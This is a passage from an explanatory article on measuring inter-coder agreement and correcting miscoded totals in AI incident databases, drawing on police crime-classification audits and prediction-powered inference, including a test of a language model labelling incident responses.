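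The best response is to report agreement for each category, along with the number of reports where both coders said yes, both said no, only the first said yes, and only the second said yes. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer and see how little evidence there is for a rare category. If the coders in the table had both said yes to one of the four disputed reports, kappa for the rare harm would have risen from 0.48 to 0.65. The same change for the common harm would have raised kappa only from 0.92 to 0.94.

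A larger random sample would help, but for a harm found in 4% of reports, coders would have to read about 1,250 reports to get 50 examples. It takes less reading to add reports that probably involve the rare harm, for instance by searching for key terms or using earlier codes. The results for that category are then based on more cases, but the overall agreement figure no longer describes the whole database, because the sample has a different mix of reports.

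### Ordered scales, several coders and several labels

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. This makes sense for a choice between fraud and privacy, but less so for a severity scale, where confusing "minor" with "serious" is a smaller mistake than confusing "none" with "fatal". Quadratic weighted kappa allows for the difference by squaring the number of levels between the two codes:

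κw = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average squared gap between the coders, and De is the average squared gap expected by chance, given how often each coder used each level.

In a hypothetical example, two coders rate 20 reports on a four-level scale (none, minor, serious, fatal). Each uses every level five times, and they disagree on four reports. Ordinary kappa is 0.73 whichever levels they confuse. If all four disagreements are by one level, the mean squared difference between their ratings (Do) is 0.2 and the value expected by chance (De) is 2.5, so weighted kappa is 0.92. If one coder chooses "none" and the other "fatal" each time, Do is 1.8 and weighted kappa falls to 0.28.

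Weighted kappa can be high even when coders often disagree about an important distinction, because it counts disagreements between adjacent levels as minor. If a company has to notify a regulator about "serious" harms but not "minor" ones, coders who regularly confuse those two levels will give the company conflicting answers. In that case it is better to measure agreement on the yes/no question of whether the harm is serious.

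Krippendorff's alpha has a similar formula, α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from the pooled codes of all coders. For unordered categories, the distance between two codes is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Ranks and quantities use other distance measures. With two coders and complete data, alpha is usually very close to kappa. Alpha is 0.48 for the rare harm and 0.92 for the common one.

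Alpha's main advantage is that it works with any number of coders and with gaps in the data. This suits projects run by volunteers, who rarely all code the same reports. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a working group that made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents from the AIAAIC repository between February and April 2024. The group's software calculated alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of the annotators' choices. Over nine rounds, the group used the results to find conflicting or unclear definitions and revise them.

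The group expects average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improves, but it could also rise because the same volunteers have spent months discussing the same definitions. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy. High alpha among newcomers who had only the written definitions would be much better evidence that those definitions are clear.

When coders can assign several labels to one report, they may agree in part. The Jaccard index measures this by dividing the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that either chose:

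J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

If one coder labels the pharmacy chatbot incident as physical, financial and privacy harm, and another labels it only as physical and privacy harm, they share two of the three labels used, so J is 2/3. A researcher can average J over all reports, so that each report counts equally, or add up the shared labels across reports and divide by the sum of the distinct labels used on each report, so that reports with many labels count more. The results can differ a lot. If the coders give one report the same single label and share one label out of five on another, the average is 0.6, but the pooled figure is 2/6, or 0.33.

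The Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement, and a few very common labels can inflate it. Treating each label as a separate yes/no decision and calculating kappa for each one avoids both problems and shows which labels coders apply inconsistently.

The table lists the measures that suit each kind of field.

| Field | Suitable measure | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| One unordered category | Cohen's kappa | Agreement on each category |
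| Ordered scale | Quadratic weighted kappa | Any boundary that triggers a decision |
| More than two coders, or missing codes | Krippendorff's alpha | Whether one coder differs from the rest |
| Several labels per report | Jaccard index | Kappa for each label |

### What counts as good enough

Researchers often describe these scores in words. On a widely used scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Krippendorff's own convention is stricter, requiring an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions and allowing only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

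Two AI incident studies from 2026 show how much the choice of scale for interpreting agreement matters. Popchanovska and colleagues found a kappa of 0.76 between their annotators, pooled over all labels, and called it substantial. By Krippendorff's convention, that score would support only tentative conclusions. Jiao and colleagues used Krippendorff's convention in their study of child-related incidents. They compared two coders' answers on a random 150 incidents before the coders discussed them. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the "failure mode", meaning what had most directly gone wrong. Both scores would count as substantial on the other scale, but Jiao and colleagues described all findings that depend on failure modes as provisional.

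Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how common the categories are. In the example of 100 reports, four disagreements produce "moderate" agreement for the rare harm and "almost perfect" agreement for the common one. For the same reason, a higher kappa doesn't show that one database has better coders than another, because its reports may just be more evenly spread across the categories.

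Disagreements between coders matter most when they could change a conclusion. Jiao and colleagues' coders had the most difficulty separating "contextual norms violation", roughly the use of a system in a setting it doesn't suit, from "governance noncompliance". They also struggled to tell improper use from malicious use. Contextual norms violation was the most common failure mode, with 398 of the 1,331 incidents, but its lead depends partly on how the coders divided incidents between it and governance noncompliance.

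Their findings on the sexualisation and sexual exploitation of children depend less on the boundary between contextual norms violation and governance noncompliance. Of 447 such incidents, 138 had contextual norms violation as the main failure, 100 had malicious use and 78 had governance noncompliance. The researchers concluded that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these cases. Moving incidents between contextual norms and governance would not change that conclusion, since neither is misuse. Confusion between improper and malicious use could matter more, so that is the boundary to recheck first.

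Coders agreed least, with a kappa of 0.58, on a flag for incidents in which a serious harm was plausible but unconfirmed. Better definitions can improve agreement only to a limited extent, because the coders are judging what might have happened from reports that don't include that information.

### A model that agreed with both annotators

Popchanovska and colleagues tested how consistently a language model, GPT-5-mini, could label responses to AI incidents. For each record, the model extracted a list of actions, such as withdrawing a product or opening an investigation, from one news article. It then assigned up to five of 32 labels to the whole list. Two annotators worked from the same lists and instructions without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

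| | Annotators 1 and 2 | Model and annotator 1 | Model and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in common | 931 | 941 | 1,059 |
| Labels that either chose | 1,417 | 1,242 | 1,306 |
| Pooled Jaccard index | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Records with identical labels | 81 of 300 | 145 of 300 | 165 of 300 |
| Pooled kappa | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers concluded that the model differed from the annotators no more than people normally differ from one another, and that its labels were suitable for analysing thousands of records together.

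Much of the disagreement between the annotators concerned how readily to add a label. Judging by the counts, annotator 1 assigned 1,083 labels, annotator 2 assigned 1,265 and the model assigned 1,100. Both annotators applied "Testing & Auditing" to the same 43 records. Annotator 2 also applied it to 14 more, while annotator 1 applied it to no others. The instructions were to assign every label that "clearly" applied, and annotator 2 seems to have had a lower threshold for what counted as clear. Stating in the codebook how much evidence a label needs could reduce such differences.

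The more generous annotator also chose 1,059 of the model's 1,100 labels. "Denial & Defensive Based Actions" was the only label on which the model agreed less with annotator 1 than annotator 2 did. Kappa was 0.48 between the model and annotator 1, compared with 0.60 between the two annotators. Whether a company's statement amounts to a denial depends partly on tone, and the list of extracted actions may have lost much of the original wording.

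None of these figures shows that the model was more accurate than the annotators. Suppose a model and two people answer a yes/no question about 100 reports, and the model gets 20 wrong. One person gets ten of those 20 right, the other person gets the other ten right, and both give the model's answer everywhere else. Each person agrees with the model on 90 reports but with the other person on only 80. Both people are right on 90 reports, and the model is right on 80. The model can therefore agree with each person more than they agree with each other and still be the least accurate of the three. Ruling this out would require expert reference labels.

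Popchanovska and colleagues wrote careful rules for separating similar labels, but neither the model nor the annotators received them. Under these rules, for example, disabling a chatbot feature is a "system restriction", while withdrawing the chatbot from one country is a "usage limitation". The researchers acknowledge that the results show how consistently people and the model interpret the label names, rather than how closely they follow the definitions. Repeating the test with the definitions would show whether the extra text improves agreement, which would help anyone deciding how long a codebook should be.

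The overall scores also apply only to these 300 records, and agreement in the full collection could be higher or lower. The researchers chose the records so that each label appeared between 10 and 50 times where possible, which gave them more examples of rare responses. The model had assigned "Incident Investigation" to about a third of all 6,893 classified records but only a sixth of the sample.

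### CSET's separate annotator files

The AI Incident Database has separate pages for CSET's individual annotators, who code each incident independently. *CSETv1_Annotator-1* gives the definitions for one annotator's fields. Separate records are valuable because researchers can usually see only the final code for an incident. Anyone with two annotators' codes could match them by incident number and calculate agreement for each field.

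The fields need different measures of agreement. Kappa is suitable for the many fields answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Weighted kappa would work better for the level of autonomy, which has three ordered values. The Jaccard index is suitable for the sector, which can have several entries. The numbers of deaths and injuries are quantities, so they need a different measure from the categorical fields. If different pairs of annotators coded different incidents, alpha could combine their results.

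Measuring agreement separately for each field would reveal disagreements that agreement on the final level of tangible harm can hide. For an incident to count as an AI harm, CSET's framework requires an AI system, a harm, a link between them and an entity that suffered the harm. Two annotators might both decide that an incident was not an AI harm, one because they thought the software was linked to the harm but was not AI, and the other because they thought it was AI but was not linked to the harm.

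Measuring agreement would also help to find mistakes in the codebook. The question for one field is whether users tested the system in operational conditions. Under the field's definition, annotators should answer "yes" if developers, producers or journalists ran the test in controlled conditions, and "no" if developers, producers or researchers ran it. The "yes" rule is identical to the one for another field, which covers developers' tests in controlled conditions. An annotator who follows the question will answer "yes" for a user's test, but one who follows the definition literally may not. Fixing this requires correcting one sentence in the codebook rather than training annotators.

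CSET reports that its annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm. Paeth and colleagues report that questions about the setting of each incident helped reduce disagreement by directing annotators to the essential details. Neither work gives an agreement figure, so it is unclear how often the annotators differed or how much the questions helped.

The annotator files could supply those figures, but if annotators corrected their own files after CSET's peer review, the files would agree more than the annotators did when working alone. CSET could show whether this happened by publishing the original codes with the date of each change.

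### Police and fraud coding

Studies of police records can measure accuracy without measuring agreement. Lab (1987), in *Accuracy of Sergeant and Clerk Offense Classification*, examined how one American police department sorted offences into the FBI's categories. Clerks and sergeants chose the correct category for more than 90% of offences. Two coders who are each right at least 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of cases, because each is wrong on at most 10%. Their actual agreement could be much higher, particularly if they make the same mistakes.

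Most of the errors involved assault and theft. Assault was understandably hard to code, since the FBI's summary system put aggravated assault among the serious "Part I" offences and simple assault in "Part II". A clerk had to judge from the account how serious the attack was, much as a coder has to judge the severity of an AI incident. But this was one department almost 40 years ago, and its error rate is weak evidence of how police now code fraud.

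Neither the Stanford taxonomy trial nor City of London Police has provided an agreement figure for fraud coding to compare with those from the AI studies. The police could produce one with little extra work, because staff already reread reports coded as "other fraud" to see whether they belong elsewhere. Before revising the list of 62 fraud categories, the force could have two of these staff separately recode the same 200 reports to learn which categories they confuse.

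## Sampling coded records and correcting the counts

Finding the errors that coders share requires comparing their codes with reference labels. Rereading every record is usually too expensive, so police auditors read a random sample. Researchers in West Virginia used such a sample to estimate how many codes were wrong and to correct the published totals. Although about 96% of the codes were right, the total for violent crime was more than a fifth too low.

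### How the West Virginia study worked

Nolan, Haas and colleagues (2006), in *Establishing the "Statistical Accuracy" of Uniform Crime Reports (UCR) in West Virginia*, studied the 2002 records of the state's 12 largest municipal police departments. They chose three departments at random and sorted the reports into 15 categories by the code police had assigned. Thirteen categories were for crimes, and the other two were for "unfounded" reports, which police had judged false or baseless, and "general incidents", such as false burglar alarms.

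Drawing a separate sample from each of these groups, or strata, is called stratified sampling. It let the researchers review 136 robberies. A plain random sample of the same overall size would have contained about 31, because robberies made up just over 1% of the records.

The size of each sample came from a formula that Nolan, Akiyama and Woods (2001) had published in *Improving Measures of Crime*:

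n = k²NPQ / (k²PQ + NE²)

Here n is the number of reports to review, N is the number in the category, P is the share the reviewers expect to be wrong, and Q is 1 − P. E is the margin of error they will accept, which was three percentage points (0.03) in West Virginia. For 95% confidence, k is 1.96.

For larceny, which is theft without force or a break-in, N was 8,428 and the researchers expected 22% of the codes to be wrong, based on earlier audits, so the formula gives a sample of about 674 reports. Only 26 of the 677 larceny reports they reviewed were miscoded, or about 4%, and with that figure the formula would have given about 160. An AI database with no earlier audits could roughly estimate P by first reading a small pilot batch from each category.

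An FBI trainer spent a day teaching the reviewers the national crime definitions. When a reviewer suspected an error, at least three members of the team read the report, always including James Nolan, who had classified crimes for more than 20 years as a police officer and FBI official. If the report was too vague to tell whether the code was wrong, they kept the officer's code. For example, one woman reported a burglary because things were missing from her home, and the reviewers left it as a burglary even though a family member might have taken them.

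This rule makes the estimated error rate too low, because some of the doubtful codes must have been wrong. The review process probably lowered it further. A second and third person read only the reports whose codes looked wrong to the first reviewer, so they could overrule a false alarm but could not catch an error the first reviewer had missed. The team did not measure agreement between reviewers because of the cost and time involved, so it is hard to tell how many errors the reviewers missed.

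The rule also pulls the corrected totals towards the recorded ones. Each simple assault in the sample represented about 15 in the full records, but each aggravated assault represented only about three. If three doubtful reports in each category had really belonged in the other, the rule would have made the corrected number of aggravated assaults about 36 too low.

### Equal error rates that don't cancel out

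Nolan and colleagues explain the correction with an invented police department that records 500 burglaries and 5,000 larcenies in a year. Reviewers read 100 records of each and find that five of the burglaries should have been recorded as larcenies and five of the larcenies as burglaries.

Equal error rates don't cancel out when the categories differ in size. If 5% of 500 records coded as burglary are actually larcenies, and 5% of 5,000 coded as larceny are actually burglaries, the corrected counts are 500 − 25 + 250 = 725 burglaries and 5,000 − 250 + 25 = 4,775 larcenies. The correction raises the burglary count by 45% and lowers the larceny count by 4.5%.

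When two categories exchange errors, the correction to the smaller one, as a share of its recorded total, is:

a × (A / B) − b

A and B are the recorded totals of the larger and smaller categories, a is the share of the larger category that belongs in the smaller one, and b is the share of the smaller category that belongs in the larger one. In the burglary example, the formula gives 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 = 0.45. The result is large mainly because A is ten times B. If the two categories were the same size, the same 5% error rates would cancel exactly in the totals.

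### A low error rate and a badly wrong total

The reviewers found 133 errors in 2,663 records (5%). After weighting each category by its size, they estimated that 1,297 of all 31,084 records (4.17%) were wrong. The table shows how those errors affected five of the categories. An aggravated assault involves a weapon or a serious injury, and a simple assault involves neither.

| Category | Recorded | Overcount | Undercount | Corrected |
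|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 673 | 42 | 277 | 908 |
| Simple assault and intimidation | 4,480 | 395 | 106 | 4,191 |
| Robbery | 366 | 6 | 102 | 462 |
| Burglary | 2,522 | 47 | 232 | 2,707 |
| Larceny | 8,428 | 324 | 119 | 8,223 |

Nearly all of the undercount in aggravated assault came from 18 of the 294 simple assaults in the sample. Police had recorded attacks with beer bottles and clubs as simple assaults, along with an attack that left the victim with a broken nose and a slight concussion. The 18 cases are only about 6% of the sample's simple assaults, but the same share of all 4,480 simple assaults is 274, which is a large addition to 673 aggravated assaults.

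The departments had recorded 1,179 violent crimes, and the corrected total was 1,521. Nolan and colleagues describe this as an undercount of 22.49%, measured as a share of the corrected total. Correcting the published figure would mean raising it by 29%. The property crime count was almost exactly right, with an overcount of 0.18%, because burglaries recorded as larcenies are still property crimes.

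When Nolan, Haas and Napier (2011) included simple assault in violent crime, the undercount fell to 0.93%. Police could evidently recognise an assault but had trouble judging how serious it was. Their paper, *Estimating the Impact of Classification Error on the "Statistical Accuracy" of Uniform Crime Reports*, offers these results as a benchmark for other studies. Merging two categories that coders confuse is an easy way to make a total reliable, but the total then measures something different. Simple assaults would make up nearly three quarters of this broader violent crime figure, so a large rise in stabbings might barely change it.

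The 95% interval for aggravated assault was 788 to 1,028, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the corrected total and the recorded 673. However, the interval's width is right only for a random sample of all 12 departments' records, and this sample came from three departments, one of which supplied more than half of it. If the other nine trained their officers differently, the true total for all 12 could easily be outside the interval. An AI database that draws on several sources has the same problem if reviewers sample only one of them.

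### Passing an audit with a large undercount

Police auditors in Los Angeles reviewed 501 aggravated assaults and 523 simple assaults from 2014. According to the department's *Crime Classification Audit* (2015), 94% of the aggravated assaults and 92% of the simple assaults had the right code, and the department "did well". But the city had recorded 10,262 aggravated assaults and 37,095 simple ones. At the sample error rates, about 616 of the aggravated assaults should have been coded as simple and about 2,968 of the simple assaults as aggravated, so the aggravated total was about 2,352 too low.

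The auditors wrote that correcting the errors would increase aggravated assaults by 19%. The city's police inspector general calculated 23%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD continued to misclassify serious attacks last year, audit finds*. The auditors' figure matches the result of dividing the 2,352 added assaults by the corrected total instead of the recorded one. Either percentage can be useful, but only the 23% is an increase over the recorded total, so anyone who publishes a correction should also give the number of incidents.

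A separate study by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015), covered seven years of records. From 3,856 reports of less serious crimes, the office estimated that the count of aggravated assaults should have been about 36% higher per year on average. It did not check for errors in the other direction. The department's own audits had found that about 6% of recorded aggravated assaults should have been recorded as simple assaults, so a net correction would be closer to 30%. Checking only for missed cases makes the correction too large whenever the category also contains cases that don't belong in it.

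The FBI accepts error rates of up to 10%, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of CPD Assault-Related Crime Statistics* (2014). Los Angeles easily met that standard. If 10% of the codes in both assault categories had been wrong, the department would still have passed, but it would have had to raise its aggravated assault total by 26%. A single limit on the error rate cannot prevent large miscounts in a small category that is easily confused with a much larger one.

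Chicago's auditors found that police had misclassified only 3.1% of assault-related events. They also found that police had not counted every victim when an attack had several, although state reporting rules required it. Reviewing codes alone would have missed this error, so reviewers should also check how many incidents or victims each record adds to the total.

### The FBI's 60 records in Milwaukee

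FBI auditors reviewed 60 incidents from Milwaukee's police, who record about 93,440 incidents and citations a year. They found five underreported offences, a rate of 8.3%. According to Prison Legal News' *FBI's National Crime Data Found to be Flawed, Manipulated*, the criminologist Richard Rosenfeld considered the sample far too small for meaningful conclusions.

The numbers support him. If the 60 incidents were a random sample, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 4% to 18%, so the audit could not establish whether Milwaukee met the FBI's 10% standard. It was even less useful for correcting the totals, because 60 records spread over many types of crime would leave most categories with only a few or none.

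The sample was small partly because the FBI had designed its reviews to check whole states. The FBI's *Quality Assurance Review Summary Local Agency Exit Briefing Packet*, from a review of the campus police at the College of New Jersey, describes the procedure. The FBI decides how many records to review for a state, then divides them among the chosen agencies according to how many crimes each one records. Auditors compare the officer's narrative in each record with the code sent to the FBI, then combine the results to judge whether the state is following the national rules. The college's police had to provide 25 serious and 25 less serious cases. This may be a reasonable way to check a state's reporting system, but a city's share of the sample is too small for judging that city.

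In a much larger internal review, Milwaukee's police reread 34,000 assault-type reports from 2006 to 2012 and found 5,307 crimes recorded as less serious than they were and 1,176 recorded as more serious, according to Murphy (2012), in *"Indignant" Police Chief Defends Department's Integrity*. The correction changed the fall in violent crime from 2010 to 2011 only slightly, from 2.3% to 2.4%.

Rereading every record also lets police correct each error. A sample shows only roughly how many records are wrong, and reviewers can identify only the wrong ones they have read. Sampling is also the wrong remedy for errors with a single mechanical cause. Milwaukee's internal investigation found incorrect coding and a badly designed records system, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Fire & Police Commission publishes crime statistics audit*. Nolan, Akiyama and Woods advise agencies to fix software errors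 in the software rather than adjust the totals. If a database's import tool codes every report from one regulator as "privacy", its owners should correct the rule and rerun it.

### Correcting an AI database

A hypothetical AI incident database has 900 incidents coded as misinformation and 100 coded as physical harm. Reviewers read a random sample of 100 misinformation incidents and all 100 physical-harm incidents. They decide that four in the first group and ten in the second belong in the other category.

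| Assigned code | Recorded | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated wrong in category | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 900 | 100 | 4 | 36 | 874 |
| Physical harm | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 126 |

The database undercounts physical harm, even though the coders' error rate was higher for that category (10%) than for the other records (4%). Ten incidents should leave the category and about 36 should join it, which raises the total from 100 to 126. The overall error rate is only 4.6%.

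The corrected total of 126 for physical harm has a wide margin of error. Sampling adds no uncertainty to the ten errors in physical harm, because the reviewers read the whole category, but each of the four errors in the misinformation sample represents nine incidents. Wilson's method, which works well for small counts, gives a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 9.8% for four errors in 100. That is 14 to 89 of the 900 incidents, so the corrected total could be from 104 to 179. The reviewers can be fairly confident that the database undercounts physical harm, but it could be by as few as four cases or as many as 79.

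The sample-size formula does not solve this problem if the reviewers use the margin from the West Virginia study. With an expected error rate of 4% and a margin of three percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 139 incidents. But three percent of 900 is 27 incidents, more than a quarter of all recorded physical harm. To estimate the number of missed cases to within about ten, the reviewers would need to read roughly 510 of the 900. It is therefore better to decide how precise the smallest important total has to be before setting the margin for the larger category.

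The reviewers could save some of this work by dividing the misinformation incidents again. Suppose 150 of the 900 mention a death, an injury or a hospital. They read all 150 and find 36 that should be physical harm, then read a random 100 of the other 750 and find none. Up to about 28 of those 750 could still be missed cases, so the corrected total would be between 126 and 154. This takes 250 readings. A simple random sample of 250 misinformation incidents, with the same 4% error rate, would give a range of about 110 to 155.

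Reading all 900 may also be realistic. At 15 minutes each, it would take one person about six weeks, and the database would then have corrected records that people could search. A police force with 37,000 assaults a year can rarely do this.

As with the recoded courier-fraud samples, the correction applies only to the period sampled. Los Angeles police argued that their error rate had been stable, so the errors affected the crime counts but not necessarily the size of the rise or fall. Milwaukee's figures are consistent with that argument. However, after Los Angeles retrained its staff, the inspector general concluded that at least some of the rise in recorded aggravated assaults in 2015 came from better coding.

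A trend can also be wrong when the error rates stay the same. If the invented database again records 100 cases of physical harm the next year, but 1,800 misinformation incidents, the same rates give a corrected total of 100 − 10 + 72 = 162. Physical harm would have risen from 126 to 162 while the recorded count stayed at 100. The 4% rate, the share of misinformation-coded incidents that really belong under physical harm, would probably change too, because it depends on what people report as well as on how well coders work. A small sample from each year is therefore more useful for a trend than one large sample from a single year.

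When counts are small, a few errors can create a false trend. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, gives the example of a place with 50 murders in one year. If the next year's count is wrong by five, murder could appear to have risen or fallen by 10%. Many categories in AI incident databases have fewer than 50 incidents a year.

Nolan, Akiyama and Woods proposed that the FBI accept corrected totals from police departments that specify the period, describe how they drew the sample, and give the errors and confidence intervals for each type of crime. Departments would adjust the totals but leave the individual records unchanged. An AI database could follow the same rules and publish the corrected total next to the recorded one. Users could then see that 100 incidents are available to read and that the best estimate of the true number is 126.

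### Reference labels when nobody has settled the facts

All of this depends on the reviewers' labels being right. In West Virginia, a reference label was the code that the FBI's definitions required for the facts in the police file. The reviewers did not investigate whether those facts were true.

The difference can be large. Nolan, Akiyama and Woods illustrate it with hypothetical data from a police department with 1,614 theft reports. Auditors read them all and find 60 (3.7%) with the wrong code. They then interview 310 victims whose reports had seemed correct, and 79 (25.5%) describe a different crime from the one in the file. For example, a report might describe a wallet stolen from a car, while the victim says the thief threatened her with a gun, which would make the crime a robbery.

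The total error rate combines the two:

ξ = P + ρ(1 − P)

P is the share of reports in which reading the report reveals an error, and ρ is the share of the remaining reports in which asking the victim reveals one. The overall share of reports with errors, ξ, is 0.037 + 0.255 × 0.963, or about 28%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 32%. These figures are invented, so they are not evidence that police files are this unreliable. However unreliable the files were, an audit that only read them would report 3.7%.

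AI incident reviewers can use the same two stages. They would first decide which code the codebook requires for the evidence in the database. They can always do this, although the code may be "not known". For the wrongful arrest in Detroit, they would decide only whether the eleven articles support the discrimination label, not how the software performed in general. For a small subsample, they could then try to check whether the evidence is complete and true by contacting the people involved or obtaining court files and system logs. Many companies would refuse to cooperate, and those that agreed might have had less to hide, so the error rate from this second stage would be less reliable than one from interviews with theft victims.

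A reference label for an AI incident is therefore best understood as the code that the stated evidence most supports on a stated date. Reviewers should change the label if a court or investigator later establishes something different. If a family claims that a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide and the company denies it, only the link between the death and the chatbot is in dispute. The reference labels could be "physical harm" for the type of harm and "alleged" for the link. A chart that counts cases with these labels should describe them as alleged.

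Sometimes reviewers have all the facts but the rules are unclear. The Los Angeles inspector general's office found that the FBI's written guidance was inconsistent on whether strangulation counts as an aggravated assault. The FBI gave conflicting answers when the office asked, and police forces around the country classified these attacks differently. Reviewers could not label an attack correctly, however much evidence they had, until someone decided on the rule. AI databases will have more of these cases, since many of their categories have no legal definition.

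Motive is also difficult to check, because a reviewer who reads the file has less to go on than the officer who spoke to the people involved. West Virginia's state research office, ORSP, used the same sampling method to study hate crimes, which police can identify only by judging why the offender acted. The same problem applies to AI codes for intent, such as whether someone spread a fake video to deceive people or as a joke.

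West Virginia's rule of giving the officer the benefit of the doubt makes some sense because the officer was at the scene. The person or model that coded an AI incident has usually worked from the same articles as the reviewer, so the reviewer has no such reason to defer. Reviewers would do better to choose a code without seeing the existing one and to mark doubtful cases as doubtful.

They can then calculate the total both ways. Suppose the 100 misinformation incidents include four clear errors and two other incidents that might be physical harm. Keeping the existing code for those two gives a corrected total of 126, and changing it gives 144. Publishing both figures shows how much the result depends on the reviewers' judgement, which the confidence interval does not account for.

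Court decisions provide a limited check on the reviewers themselves. Reviewers could code a decided case from the early news coverage alone and then compare their label with the court's findings. Incidents that reach a court are unusual, so the results might not apply to the rest of the database, but reviewers who often got these cases wrong would have good reason to use "not known" more often.

### Prediction-powered inference

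Statisticians have since developed a more general form of the West Virginia correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of reliable labels with a much larger set of predictions from a machine-learning system. The method produces valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the system makes its predictions. Codes assigned by volunteers could be used in place of the predictions.

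To estimate an average or a share, the method adds two terms, which *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies with limited data, describes as one for efficiency and one to correct for bias:

estimate = average prediction in the large set + average of (reference label − prediction) in the reviewed sample

When we estimate the share of incidents that involve physical harm, the prediction is 1 if the coder assigned the physical harm code and 0 otherwise. The reference label works the same way. The difference in the second term is therefore +1 for a case the coder missed, −1 for a case the coder wrongly included, and 0 for a correct code.

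Suppose a database is ten times larger than the invented one, with 1,000 of its 10,000 incidents coded as physical harm. Reviewers read 500 incidents chosen at random from the whole database and find 18 missed cases and five wrongly included ones. The corrected estimate is 10% + (18 − 5)/500 = 12.6%, or 1,260 incidents, which is proportionally the same correction as the earlier one from 100 to 126. This formula requires a simple random sample. If reviewers read equal numbers from each category, they have to weight the results by category size, as Nolan and colleagues did.

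The reviewers could also ignore the existing codes and use only their own 500 labels. If 63 of the 500 incidents involved physical harm, the estimate would be the same 12.6%, but with a margin of about 290 incidents in either direction, compared with about 190 when they use the existing codes. The codes help because most are right, so the reviewers only have to estimate the errors, which vary much less than the labels.

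*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much this reduces reviewing. The number of reliable labels needed falls by roughly R² × 100%, where R² measures how closely the predictions follow those labels. In this example R² is about 0.60, so around 200 reviewed incidents would give the same precision as 500 without the codes. The paper also warns that researchers who plan a study as if the predictions were as good as expert labels will choose a sample that is too small.

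Poor predictions can make the original method less precise than using the reviewed labels alone, because it has to correct many errors. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose a weight, λ, for the predictions. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. A database could therefore use the same procedure for every category, with the existing codes given less weight in categories that its coders handle badly.

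Besides totals, Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the method to medians, other quantiles and regression, which researchers use to study how one variable changes with another. A researcher comparing how common physical harm is in healthcare and in education could use the method to allow for coding errors that are more frequent in one sector than the other, which correcting the overall total would not do.

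Reviewers still need to check a reasonable number of incidents, and ten, as in MIT's pilot, would be far too few. The standard intervals rely on an approximation that improves as the sample grows and can be poor when errors are rare. For four errors in 100, the usual formula gives a range of 0.2% to 7.8%, or about one to 71 of the 900 misinformation incidents, while Wilson's method gives 14 to 89. For a rare harm in a small database, reviewers would do better to calculate errors separately for each category and use an interval designed for small counts.

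## Checking what was left out, and pressure to record less

Rereading coded records can reveal wrong codes, but not reports that nobody recorded. Inspectors examined 513 incidents in England and Wales in which a victim reported stalking, harassment or controlling behaviour and no other crime. Police gave 74% of them the right code and 5% the wrong one, and recorded no crime at all for the other 21%. An auditor who read only the recorded crimes would have found an error rate of about 6% (5 out of every 79) and missed the 21% that were never recorded.

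These figures come from *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025 by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales (known as HMIC until 2017). In its audits, HMICFRS looks mainly for recording errors, meaning reports wrongly left out or wrongly counted.

### Starting from the call

To find unrecorded crimes, the inspectors start with what the public told the police. When someone rings to report a burglary, a call handler opens an incident log and gives it an opening code for what the caller seems to describe. Once police know more, they add a closing code for what they think happened. The inspectors listen to the call, read the log, decide which crimes the Home Office rules required the police to record, and check whether they did.

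HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), the report on the first national inspection in this series, explains why the sample has to be based on opening codes. If police wrongly close a burglary as a "suspicious incident", it will not appear in a sample of incidents closed as burglaries. In one case a woman rang at night because someone was trying her patio door and scraping the lock. Officers told her it was only a suspicious act, since they could not know what the person intended. Under the rules, they should have recorded an attempted burglary.

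HMICFRS's *Victim service assessment* (2021) describes the sample design for the 2021–25 audits. For each police force, inspectors drew separate random samples of violence, sexual offences and all other crimes except fraud from a three-month period. They weighted the results because violence and sexual offences made up more of the sample than of recorded crime. They aimed for a 95% confidence interval of at most ±5 percentage points for each group and ±3 for all crime.

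Inspectors calculate the sample size in much the same way as the West Virginia researchers did. If they expect a large force to have recorded 90% of violent crimes, they need a sample of about 138 crimes. Some calls about violence turn out not to involve a crime, so they allow 1.4 incidents per crime and review about 194. For its first national audit, HMIC cautiously assumed 75%, which would require 288 crimes. Anyone auditing a database for the first time should be similarly cautious.

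A crime registrar from another force reviews the inspectors' decisions. The force under inspection can dispute them, but the inspectorate has the final say. In 2014, HMIC also took its sample from a period before it announced the inspection, so that police could not improve their recording in response.

### From 800,000 missing crimes to 285,000

The table shows the estimated percentage of reported crimes that police recorded, excluding fraud.

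| Audit | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

In 2014, HMIC also found that police had correctly classified 96% of the crime records it reviewed. But they were failing to record almost one crime in five, or more than 800,000 a year.

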